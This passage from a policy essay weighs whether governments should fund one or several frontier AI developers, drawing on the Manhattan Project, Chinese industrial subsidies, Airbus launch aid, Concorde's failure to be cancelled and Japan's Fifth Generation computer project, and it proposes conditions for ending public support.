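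This arithmetic counts a failure only as wasted money. But each extra frontier developer could also cause a severe accident, so more attempts make both success and disaster more likely. Nelson's argument works best for safety research, such as finding ways to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, where a failed attempt usually wastes only time and money. A state could fund many teams to do such research without paying for another frontier developer.

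### Several methods in one organisation

A single recipient can also try more than one approach. In May 1942, the scientists advising the American atomic bomb programme could not tell which method of making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, was most promising. According to the official history reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, they recommended pursuing all the methods as fast as possible. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, warned that dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

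He was right to be cautious. Many scientists at first considered the centrifuge the best hope for separating uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, but the programme couldn't make it work and cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. The early enthusiasts had not been foolish, though, because the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries, as Scherer notes.

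By the spring of 1944, none of the remaining uranium methods had reached the enrichment the bomb needed. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. General Leslie Groves, the programme's director, had a thermal diffusion plant built quickly. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* explains that making enough uranium for the war's only uranium bomb took the combined output of three plants, each using a different method.

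The plutonium work also had a crisis that July, when tests proved that the intended bomb design could not work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks around implosion, until then a backup design. Rival companies would have found it much harder to share half-finished material or move staff between projects so quickly.

But a single programme can also overlook a method. The Manhattan Project's leaders passed over thermal diffusion at the start, and it was available in 1944 only because Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy. A state that backs one AI developer could require it to maintain several lines of research, but the state would still need some independent teams to pursue ideas the developer had rejected. A company under pressure to earn revenue is also more likely than a wartime government to drop a line of research that looks second best.

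### What happened when China spread its subsidies

Nelson's example and the bomb programme concern invention. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) examines ordinary industrial support, using about 1.5 million yearly records of medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. Most of the analysis covers firms with no foreign owners and at most a minority state share.

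They wanted to know whether firms became more productive when local governments spread support more widely within an industry. Productivity here means the output a firm gets from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. To measure the spread, they squared each recipient's share of the subsidies, added the squares and subtracted the sum from one. A single recipient gives a score of 0, three equal recipients give 0.67, and very many equal recipients give almost 1.

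Aghion and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time. They left a firm's own subsidy out of its spread score so that a government's habit of favouring successful firms would not bias the result. Moving from a score of 0 to 1 was associated with productivity about 3.9% higher for subsidies, 8.6% to 10.3% higher for tax breaks, and 5.7% to 8.5% higher for cheap loans. The effect for subsidies roughly tripled when the measure gave more weight to young firms, but it did not increase when the measure gave more weight to large firms.

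Taken literally, the basic estimate means that moving from one subsidised firm to three equal ones would raise productivity by about 2.6%. In an industry with very high fixed costs, the loss of scale could easily outweigh that gain.

Some of the results weaken the case for supporting several firms. Subsidies spread evenly across firms slightly slowed the shift of market share towards the most productive ones, though such shifts accounted for only about 5% of productivity. Aghion and colleagues conclude that subsidies work better in industries that were already competitive, but their estimate of this effect is close to zero and not statistically significant.

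The study has other limits. Cities that spread their subsidies widely may also have been better governed in other ways, and comparing each firm with itself over time doesn't fully rule that out. The firms sold everything from furniture to computers in a market large enough for several efficient producers. Aghion and colleagues accept that economies of scale could matter more in a smaller country, but suggest that such a country could get its competition from abroad, as South Korea did when it made the firms it supported compete on world markets.

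Their explanation also applies poorly to frontier AI. In their theory, firms avoid each other by entering different markets. Equal tax breaks draw them into the same market, where they have to innovate to stay ahead, but a break for only one firm changes nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete directly, so they need no subsidy to bring them into the same market. Their argument that firms have less reason to lobby for support they must share with rivals does apply to frontier AI.

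The broader evidence on industrial policy has become more favourable. A well-known study of Turkey in the 1960s found that productivity grew faster in industries without tariff protection, but Ann Harrison later showed that the result did not survive more rigorous statistical tests. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) conclude in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* that much of the older work similarly measured correlations that were hard to interpret. Newer studies are more rigorous and generally more positive, though the effects depend heavily on context. This is encouraging for governments that want to help an industry, but it doesn't show how many firms they should help.

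### Do the conditions for one recipient hold in 2026?

The economic case for a single recipient is strongest when several conditions hold together.

| Condition | United States | A country such as South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| An adequate attempt needs most of the available money | No | Probably, if the goal is the frontier |
| Nobody else would pay for a comparable attempt | No | Probably |
| Support would make a foreign rival withdraw | Very unlikely | No |
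| The best approach is known, or the recipient will try several | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The recipient still faces strong competition | Yes | Yes, if it has to compete with foreign models |

In the United States, private money already pays for several frontier AI developers. According to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic that month found that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. The United States therefore doesn't need to concentrate public money in one developer to reach the necessary scale.

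The market may become concentrated even without state support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Favouring one of the two could leave the government with even fewer developers to choose from later.

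South Korea has a stronger economic case for one recipient, because its whole budget is small by frontier standards. But it isn't clear how much money an adequate attempt needs. Korea's goal is to match the best Chinese models, and China's six leading AI firms together have only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Motif, a small company that joined late, had the best test results in Korea's contest. Before committing all the money to one project, the ministry could ask every bidder what it would build with a third, two thirds and all of the budget.

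## Why did Airbus succeed, and what did it cost?

In the late 1960s, European governments began funding an airliner to compete with those of Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, the American makers that dominated the market. This effort grew into Airbus, which caught up with Boeing about 35 years later. Airbus is probably the most successful national champion in any high-technology industry, though it started far behind the leaders and nobody chose it for its attention to safety.

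### From the A300 to parity with Boeing

France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to build the A300, a wide-bodied jet for medium distances. The British government pulled out in 1969, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed to make the wings. French and German manufacturers founded Airbus as a consortium in 1970. Spain's CASA joined the next year, and British Aerospace took a fifth of the shares in 1979.

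European manufacturers had already tried to sell their own jets, often with public money. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, list 117 deliveries of the British Trident, 54 of the British VC-10 and 10 of the French Mercure. By 1984 Boeing had delivered 1,834 of its 727s. Airbus succeeded after a long run of disappointments, so judging this kind of support by Airbus alone makes it look more reliable than it was.

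The A300 filled a gap because it was smaller and had a shorter range than the American wide-bodies, but carried more people than the narrow-bodies and cost less to run. Even so, airlines were slow to buy it. Airbus delivered only 57 in the first five years, from 1974 to 1978, while the American makers delivered 1,246 large jets. In 1977 Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, took four A300s on trial and ordered 23 a year later. Deliveries reached 46 in 1982, then fell to 21 in 1983, after Boeing brought out a close competitor, the 767.

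Baldwin and Krugman thought this slow start was an important reason why Airbus would probably have failed as a private project. The governments kept paying, and funded more than one model. The A320, which entered service in 1988, took Airbus into the much larger market for jets with about 150 seats. In 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time, 305 to 281.

By then, fewer American companies made large jets. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had each built a three-engined wide-body in the early 1970s for a market too small for both, and both lost heavily. Lockheed stopped making civil aircraft, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Without Airbus, airlines would have had to buy all their large jets from Boeing.

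### How launch aid works

The main form of support was launch aid, a government loan for developing a new aircraft. It works in four steps.

1. Airbus plans an aircraft and estimates what it will cost to develop.
2. The partner governments lend part of that sum. An agreement between the United States and Europe in 1992 limited their share to 33%.
3. Airbus repays the loans, with interest, through a charge on each aircraft it delivers.
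4. If too few aircraft sell, Airbus doesn't have to repay the rest, and taxpayers bear the loss. If the aircraft sells very well, some contracts give the government a royalty.

Baldwin and Krugman point out that such a loan is called debt but works much more like shares, because the lender gets its money back only if the business does well. A commercial lender would charge extra for that risk, so a government that doesn't is subsidizing the business by that amount.

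Suppose a government borrows at 5% a year and lends Airbus $1 billion at the same rate. For simplicity, all repayments arrive after ten years, when the full debt, including interest, is $1,629 million. Airbus owes $3.26 million for each of the first 500 aircraft. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Aircraft sold | Chance | Airbus repays | Value when the loan was made |
|---|---|---|---|
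| 500 or more | 60% | $1,629 million | $1,000 million |
| 250 | 30% | $814 million | $500 million |
| None | 10% | Nothing | Nothing |

On average, the government gets back only $750 million, measured in money at the time of the loan, so the loan includes a $250 million subsidy. A private lender would have to charge about 8% to break even. If the aircraft succeeds, however, the public accounts will show that Airbus repaid the loan in full with interest, but they won't show the subsidy.

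Governments also lent money for the A380, the largest airliner in the world, but Airbus ended production in 2021 after 251 deliveries, far fewer than it had hoped for. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, describes how Germany also protected its partner in Airbus against changes in exchange rates. This was valuable because airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, while Airbus paid most of its workers in European currencies.

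A government that lends to an AI developer on these terms would lose money from a delay, as a shareholder would. AI models also go out of date too quickly for this kind of loan. A successful airframe sells for about twenty years, which gave the A300 time to recover from a bad start, but a frontier model may lead for only a few months.

### Who gained and who paid

Baldwin and Krugman modeled the competition between the A300 and the 767 to find out how the subsidy affected Europe, the United States and the rest of the world. Boeing built the 767 despite the subsidy, so the subsidy had not driven out the foreign rival as it does in Brander and Spencer's theory. If Europe gained from the A300, the gain had to come mainly from cheaper or better aircraft for its airlines and their passengers.

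To illustrate with invented figures, suppose airlines buy 100 aircraft a year: 30 in Europe, 40 in the United States and 30 elsewhere. Boeing builds all of them for $70 million each and sells them for $100 million each. Airbus then enters with a subsidy and takes 40 of the sales, and the price falls to $90 million. Each Airbus costs $96 million to develop and build.

| Region | Airlines save | Makers' profits change by | Net effect |
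|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the cost of the subsidy | $300 million | −$240 million | +$60 million |
| United States | $400 million | −$1,800 million | −$1,400 million |
| Elsewhere | $300 million | None | +$300 million |

Europe comes out slightly ahead here, although Airbus loses money on every aircraft. If each Airbus cost more than $97.5 million to build, Europe would come out behind. The world as a whole is worse off by more than $1 billion a year because Airbus builds 40 aircraft that Boeing could have built for less. In practice, demand would grow as prices fell, which would offset part of that loss.

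In the early years, before the 767, no other aircraft was quite like the A300, so airlines everywhere gained a product they would not otherwise have had, and only European taxpayers stood to lose. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that the United States gained from Airbus at first and lost after 1982, so the overall result depends on how much weight the early years get.

In 1995 Damien Neven and Paul Seabright compared simulations of the industry with and without Airbus. Their model covered whole families of aircraft and let costs fall as a maker built more. They found that Airbus would probably earn a positive return for Europe, though largely at the expense of American makers' profits. The gain to airlines was modest. A third maker put pressure on prices, but splitting production among more firms raised costs.

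In a 2004 study of actual prices and sales, Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik reported that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after governments agreed in 1992 to cut the subsidies, which is consistent with a 5% rise in the makers' costs. Part of the taxpayers' money had therefore reached airlines, and perhaps their passengers, through lower prices. Irwin and Pavcnik also predicted that the A380 would take more sales from Airbus's own wide-bodies than from the Boeing 747.

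These studies measure profits and prices more easily than invention. ITIF (2018), an American think tank, argues that subsidised competition harms passengers in the long run. Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion on the 787 before it sold one, and it must spread that cost over its sales. If Airbus takes some of those sales, Boeing has less to invest in its next aircraft. The argument has some force in an industry with such high fixed costs, but a monopolist would have had less reason to build the 787, because airlines that wanted a fuel-efficient jet could not have gone to a competitor for one.

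Airlines and their passengers benefited most clearly. Airbus and its workers also gained, while Boeing lost profits and European taxpayers bore the risk. The result for taxpayers varied by aircraft, since the A320 sold in the thousands and the A380 sold far fewer.

### Seventeen years of dispute

Other industries paid part of the cost. In 2004, the United States abandoned the 1992 agreement and challenged Airbus's subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between governments. The EU brought a parallel case over Boeing. The WTO found that both companies had received unlawful support, Airbus through launch aid and Boeing through research funding and tax breaks.

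According to Air Freight News' *US and EU near deadline on $11.5 billion tariffs*, the WTO allowed the United States in 2019 to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, including cheese. In 2020 it allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods, including tobacco and spirits. Cheesemakers and distillers lost customers because of a dispute they had no part in.

The WTO also acted far too slowly to affect the competition between Airbus and Boeing. Fifteen years passed between the first complaint and the first authorised tariffs. By then Airbus had overtaken Boeing, developed the A380 and, after it had flown for more than a decade, announced the end of its production. If a government broke trade rules to support an AI developer, a ruling that took as long would come many generations of models too late.

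In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years and to finance large civil aircraft only on market terms. The suspension began on 4 July for British goods and 11 July for EU goods, according to the US Trade Representative's notice, *Suspension of Action* (2021).

When the five years ran out in July 2026, nobody reimposed the tariffs. The European Commission extended its suspension because the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs, as MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026) reported. Britain acknowledged that the arrangement continued. The United States issued no statement that month but kept its tariffs suspended, according to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency.

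President Trump declared on 9 July that imports of aircraft, engines and parts threatened national security. The proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) orders negotiations with other countries but imposes no tariffs. It requires a progress report within 180 days, by early January 2027. The American aerospace industry had argued against tariffs because it buys many of its parts abroad.

A new loan has put the truce at risk. In June 2026 the EU's public bank, the EIB (2026), announced €3 billion of financing for research at Airbus and signed the first €1 billion. Boeing asked the US government to press for details. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that he still had not received any and called Airbus a "national champion" that Europe had supported for decades.

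The EU replied that the money supports a broad research programme in civil aviation, defence and security, and is "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program", according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), which also noted that neither side had reimposed its tariffs. How much subsidy the €3 billion loan contains depends on its interest rate. It contains none at the market rate and about €60 million a year at two percentage points below it. Greer can't tell how much subsidy there is until he sees the terms, and governments that lend to AI developers will face the same suspicion from abroad if they keep their terms secret.

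### Does the Airbus case apply to AI?

Airbus's success was likely to benefit people outside the company because the market was close to a monopoly, the customers were hard to please, and independent authorities checked that the aircraft were safe.

Frontier AI doesn't meet the first condition. Several American developers already compete closely, with open-weight models not far behind, so one more general-purpose developer would add little competition. A country might still want one to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, but that wouldn't make products cheaper. A state has a better chance of repeating the A300's success if its developer makes something the leaders don't offer. Japan is closer to this approach with Noetra, which plans to build a model for robots and machines, than Korea is with its attempt to match the best Chinese models.

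The second condition partly holds. Airlines know what an aircraft costs them in fuel and repairs, and a crash would lose them passengers as well as money. Companies that buy AI can also test it and change supplier. But they are a weaker safeguard than airlines, because an airline has its own passengers and crew on board, while an AI developer's customers may lose nothing when a model harms strangers.

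The third condition is mostly missing for frontier AI. A new airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation authority has certified it, and other countries decide for themselves whether to accept it. France and Germany could pay for the A300, but they couldn't put it into service in the United States unless American regulators agreed. Certification can fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX, but it applied to Airbus and its rivals alike, whether or not they were subsidized. California's law requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but developers don't need a safety certificate to release a model. A state that supported an AI developer as Europe supported Airbus would be copying the subsidy without the certification system that made the aircraft safe.

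Airbus was also a challenger, and airlines gained because government support for it narrowed the gap between the leading aircraft maker and the second. In Armstrong's model of an AI race, a narrower gap makes the winner less careful. A government could therefore repeat Airbus's commercial success and still make an AI race more dangerous. Aircraft makers also compete hard, but certification limits how much safety they can give up to win.

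Favouring a developer that already leads would be like subsidising Boeing in 1970. The subsidy might have produced better aircraft sooner, but airlines would have had even less choice, and nothing in Airbus's history suggests that Boeing would have become more careful. The closest parallel to supporting Airbus is supporting a safety-focused developer that is still well behind. Europe's experience suggests that such a developer can catch up, but Airbus needed more than three decades, backing from several governments and a product cycle slow enough to let it recover from its mistakes.

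## Why was Concorde not cancelled?

Britain and France developed Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in the same years as Airbus. Airbus eventually sold aircraft all over the world, but Concorde had only two buyers, both owned by the governments that had paid for it. According to *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007), Britain wanted to abandon the project at least four times between 1964 and 1974, but kept paying until Concorde carried passengers.

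### A treaty without an exit

In March 1959 a committee led by the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state laboratory, recommended that Britain build a long-range supersonic airliner. It estimated that development would cost £75–95 million and thought airlines might want 150 to 500 supersonic aircraft by 1970. At a 1998 reunion of ministers, officials and engineers, recorded in *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), an official who later estimated Concorde's costs recalled that the committee had no economists. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first proposed a joint project to France, told the same meeting that he had wanted a partner partly because the Treasury would find a joint project harder to cancel.

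By November 1962 the estimated cost had reached £150–170 million. The Cabinet approved the project, although neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline, would risk their own money. R. A. Butler, who had chaired the committee studying the plan, had predicted that his colleagues would approve it and regret it.

The treaty, published as the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has only seven articles. Britain and France agreed to share the work, spending and proceeds equally. They set no limit on cost and gave neither side a right to leave. Peter Thorneycroft, who did much of the negotiating, told an official in his office that you couldn't start something so large with the French by assuming you would stop. Others at the reunion remembered a less friendly reason, that British officials expected the French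 to back out.

### Britain tries to leave

In October 1964 a new Labour government announced that it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently, intending to cancel it. Roy Jenkins, the minister responsible, learned of the plan only the day before the Cabinet approved it. France kept open the threat of suing at the International Court in The Hague. The government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million, more than twice its half share of the original estimate. Britain would then have paid much of the cost of an aircraft credited entirely to France. In January 1965 the government dropped its plan to cancel.

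Jenkins later heard, but couldn't fully verify, that France had been about to accept cancellation. Handel Davies, an engineer close to the French officials, thought France would have sued. Jenkins believed that a private approach could have ended the project, but that the public announcement had made France defend it.

### From 74 options to nine orders

Concorde had very little weight to spare, so each added part required more fuel, which required a stronger structure. In 1967 Peter Champion, a forecaster at the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), predicted large overruns. His managing director told him to tear up the forecast. The actual overruns were slightly larger than Champion had predicted.

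That year 16 airlines held 74 options on Concorde, but these only reserved places in the delivery queue. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, could carry three times as many people far more cheaply. Concorde was also noisy, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land.

In June 1970 officials told the new minister of technology, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. But Rippon told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge, according to archival research in *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023). In September the Cabinet Secretary reported that further spending would lose money even on the most favourable assumptions, not counting what had already been spent. According to Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, ministers continued because they feared a lawsuit and did not want to upset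 France while Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community.

Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and the market collapsed. In July 1974 the two governments agreed to finish only 16 production aircraft. With four earlier test aircraft, that made 20. British Airways, BOAC's successor, bought five and Air France four. The governments later gave the airlines five unsold production aircraft, and the remaining two were used for testing. Passenger flights began in January 1976. Three years later the British government wrote off the £160 million that British Airways had used to buy its aircraft.

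The first two estimates below come from Owen. The next two figures come from Parliament's official record, Hansard (1974) and Hansard (1979), and the last comes from Myddelton.

| Date | Amount | What it covers | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | £75–95 million | Development, long-range version | 1959 estimate |
| 1962 | £150–170 million | Development, both countries | 1962 estimate |
| 1974 | £1,070 million | Development, both countries | January 1974 |
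| To end of 1978 | £1,960 million | All net British spending | 1979 |
| Whole project | £9,600 million | Total loss, both countries | 2007 |

Inflation makes the overrun look worse than it was. Between 1962 and 1973 the estimated development cost rose more than sixfold in cash terms but roughly threefold in real terms. About two-thirds of the real increase came from extra development work, and the rest from correcting earlier estimates.

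### Henderson's two errors

David Henderson had been chief economist at the ministry that sponsored Concorde. In *Two British Errors* (1977) he compared the costs and benefits of Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations. Both programmes were still running, so his calculation was partly a forecast. He estimated their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, which was 12 to 13 times the research spending of all British universities at the time.

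Henderson also put money values on Concorde's less tangible effects. He valued its prestige and useful spin-offs at about as much as the harm from its noise and flights over other countries. He estimated a further loss of £28 million from its effect on the balance of payments. These values were guesses, but they would have to be wildly wrong to make up for Concorde's losses.

He blamed the way officials worked. Engineers who favoured the programmes dominated the advice to ministers, departments kept information from one another, and officials advised anonymously, so nobody felt responsible for being wrong. Nobody independent could check the claims. For example, when the reactor's supporters said it was cheaper than American designs, the state electricity company refused to give the Ministry of Power's scientists the figures they needed to test this. The first station opened 13 years late,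 and no other country bought the design.

Kelsey largely confirms this account but finds that, on Concorde, many officials wanted to stop by 1970 and ministers were the ones withholding information. The prime minister, Edward Heath, then set up an independent staff to advise the Cabinet. In November 1971 its head called Concorde "a commercial disaster" that should never have been started, but recommended continuing for political reasons. Kelsey argues that the best opportunity to cancel had passed by then.

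### Was it the sunk cost fallacy?

People commit the sunk cost fallacy when they continue with something because of what they have already put into it. Suppose a project has cost £900 million, which can't be recovered, and needs another £200 million to finish. If it will then earn £150 million, finishing it loses a further £50 million, so the owner should stop. If it will earn £250 million, the owner should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose £850 million.

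In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested how people handle such choices. They asked people to imagine running a company that was developing an aircraft invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of the 48 people told that the company had already spent 90% of its $10 million budget, 41 chose to spend the rest. Only 10 of 60 others agreed to spend the same last $1 million on a new project. These choices were hypothetical, but the researchers found a similar effect with real theatre tickets. People who had paid full price for a season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who had received a random discount, though the difference disappeared in the second half.

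Some people call this the Concorde fallacy. The figures that Tony Benn, the industry secretary, gave Parliament in March 1974 let us check whether the name is fair. They cover Britain's share, in January 1974 prices.

| | Stop now | Finish 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Development money already spent | £405 million | £405 million |
| Public money still needed, after any sales | £80 million | £205–245 million |

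The first row is the same in both columns, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Finishing would cost £125–165 million more than stopping, even before counting British Airways' operating losses, so on these figures Britain should have stopped.

But the table leaves out the French claim. In 1970 the attorney-general had estimated possible damages at £40 million to £230 million. At £40 million, stopping was cheaper even if Britain was certain to lose in court. At £230 million, finishing was cheaper if the chance of having to pay was above a threshold of roughly 54% to 72%. Allowing for inflation since 1970 lowers that threshold somewhat. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty would have, but ministers couldn't be sure of that when they decided.

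The records show little sign of the pure sunk-cost fallacy. The Cabinet Secretary had explicitly disregarded past spending, and in 1974 the finance minister argued for cancellation because of the losses still to come. Benn came closest to the fallacy when he told Parliament that "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" deserved respect.

### Why the money kept coming

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why managers of state firms in socialist economies gave so little attention to costs. They expected the state to rescue their firms with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, so they gained little by saving money.

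A state can create this expectation even if it reasons correctly about sunk costs. Suppose a firm knows that an aircraft will cost £3 billion and be worth £2 billion, but tells the government it will cost £1 billion. Once the government has spent £1.5 billion, finishing the aircraft costs another £1.5 billion, which is less than the aircraft is worth, so the government pays. It ends up £1 billion worse off than if it had never started. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin set out a general version of this argument in 1995. To avoid this outcome, a government has to convince the firm before the first payment that it will refuse to cover overruns.

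Concorde's manufacturers had strong reason to expect more money. Until 1968 their contracts covered all their costs and added a profit. The project was too large relative to the companies for heavy penalties to be practical, and the official in charge said his only means of control was to cancel the whole project. The treaty made cancellation very difficult.

Jobs and prestige added to the pressure to continue. Concorde supported up to 21,000 British jobs in 1974, including 9,000 in Bristol, where Benn had his parliamentary seat. At a mass meeting there, someone handed him a note warning that his job depended on the workers. Myddelton found no evidence that this influenced Benn's decisions. According to one official, the two leaders at the July 1974 summit took 15 minutes to agree that honour ruled out cancellation.

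The United States had its own supersonic airliner programme but no treaty partner. In March 1971, Congress voted to stop funding the programme, although taxpayers had already spent more than $1 billion on it.

### Was it a fair price for diplomacy?

Continuing might still have been worthwhile if it won Britain goodwill in Europe or developed skills for later aircraft. The evidence that it won goodwill is weak. France vetoed Britain's first application to the EEC about six weeks after the treaty. In 1970 Foreign Office officials thought that leaving Concorde would have little effect on the new negotiations. Britain also withdrew from Airbus in 1969 and still joined the EEC in 1973. Heath could reasonably have wanted to avoid any risk during the talks, but that reason no longer applied by 1974.

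Myddelton cites a survey that found Concorde had more than 700 British suppliers, many of which gained expertise. But a 1971 study of suppliers found that most of the work was straightforward, and that the evidence for spin-offs was too weak to justify large projects. The collaboration with France may have helped Airbus later, though some British officials thought France had gained more of the technology. Concorde also took money from subsonic airliners. In December 1970 the Cabinet refused to fund one, the BAC 3-11, partly because it couldn't afford to fund Concorde as well.

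The jobs argument for keeping Concorde was also weaker than it looked. In April 1974 officials reported that the aircraft industry had plenty of other work and that cancellation would have little effect on it. Stopping at 16 aircraft was a reasonable compromise, since the manufacturers' plan for an improved Concorde could have cost Britain as much as £515 million.

### What should end support for an AI developer?

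Lack of review wasn't the problem with Concorde, since ministers reconsidered it every three to six months for years. They had never agreed what finding would end it. In 1968 Britain and France did agree to judge the aircraft by its commercial prospects, but not how bad those prospects had to be, and by the end of 1969 they were arguing about what the agreement meant. A promise to stop supporting an AI developer if its safety proved "unsatisfactory" would have the same weakness. A government could instead name the facts in advance:

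- The developer refuses an inspection, or leaves a serious security weakness unrepaired after a fixed deadline.
- It releases a model that has failed its own safety tests.
- It drops a safety commitment for which the state chose it.
- The agreed safety work will cost more than a ceiling set at the start.
- Rivals without support meet the same safety standard.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook because the developer would have done nothing wrong, even though public money would no longer be buying extra safety.

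Generous funding can help with safety. Concorde's makers flew about 5,500 hours of tests, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747. But Concorde couldn't carry passengers without a certificate, so its makers had to spend money on testing. An AI developer with the same freedom from financial pressure could instead spend its money on making its models more capable.

Someone also has to be free to say that the conditions for stopping have been met. Many people knew about Concorde's problems, but each had a reason to keep quiet or lacked the power to act.

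| Who knew | What limited them | Who might be in that position with AI |
|---|---|---|
| BAC's forecaster | His employer depended on the project | The developer's safety staff |
| Ministry officials | Their minister chose what the Cabinet saw | Officials running the support programme |
| The state airline | The government owned it | Public agencies told to use the models |
| Heath's advisers | They reported after the best moment had passed | A review body set up after the award |

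Myddelton's remedy, according to his publisher, the IEA, is an "exit champion" who would argue at regular intervals for abandoning the project and publish the evidence. For an AI developer, the exit champion should report to the legislature, have access to the developer's records from the first day, and not depend for their career on the ministry that chose the developer. Publishing the evidence would be the hardest part. Before 1974, a parliamentary committee printed asterisks in place of some of Concorde's costs, and ministers would have stronger grounds for secrecy if an AI developer worked with classified data. Even if the evidence stayed secret, the exit champion could at least publish which of the agreed conditions the developer had broken.

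## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project and the national computer makers show?

Concorde overran every early estimate of its cost. By contrast, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which began in 1982, ran only one year late and beat its main speed target, but Japan's computer makers did not want what it produced. The state's mistake was its choice of technology. In the 1960s, Britain and France had instead each assembled a single national computer maker and let it decide what to build.

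### A computer built for reasoning

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979. About a hundred committee members met more than a hundred times and considered options including supercomputers, workstations and large databases. By the end of 1980 they had settled on machines for logical inference. This account comes from an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

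A logical inference is a small step of reasoning. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chika's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a computer can infer that Aiko is Chika's grandmother. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. Ordinary computers of the day carried out one instruction after another, but many of those steps don't depend on one another, so a machine with many processors could in principle do them at the same time. The committee wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors that made between 100 million and a billion inferences a second.

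MITI and the computer industry set up a central institute for the project, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, began with about forty engineers, all under 35, on loan for three years. Most came from competing companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Noetra borrows staff in much the same way. By fiscal year 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and another 500 people worked on the project at the companies under subcontract, according to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*.

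MITI paid for all the research. It spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion in the following three, and 3.6 billion in an extra year for improvements and evaluation. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million.

### What ICOT delivered

*第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), the official final evaluation by the committee responsible for promoting the research (電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会), concluded that the project had opened a new generation of computers. The details in the report are more mixed.

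| Planned | Delivered by 1993 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | Just over 150 million |
| A prototype with about 1,000 processors | Five models with more than 1,000 processors between them, 512 of them in the largest |
| A logic language and machines designed to run it | The language KL1 and a complete operating system |
| Interfaces that handle speech, images and ordinary language | Tools for Japanese text, but no finished interface |
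| Applications that use stored knowledge | About 20 experimental systems, for law, genetics, chip design and other fields |

Some of this research was excellent. A theorem-proving program ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, and it solved some open problems in algebra. The speedup was a real advance because programs with such irregular workloads are hard to divide among processors. The legal software compared a new case with past judgments and suggested which laws might apply.

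But the applications remained demonstrations. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, had helped to alarm his country about the project with a 1983 book. His later review with Shrobe, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), confirmed that the hardware had reached its planned speed. It also reported that the computer makers had nevertheless become disenchanted, because customers saw no stream of useful applications and the programming language was outside the mainstream.

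The speech and image work failed because, as ICOT found, a computer would need an enormous store of organised background knowledge to interpret speech and images. From the middle of the project, ICOT therefore concentrated on ways to write knowledge down. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, later avoided much of that problem. *A Constraint and Object Oriented Fifth Generation Programming Language and its Compiler* (2022) acknowledges that the development of neural networks has weakened logic programming's advantage in computer reasoning.

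### How ordinary computers caught up

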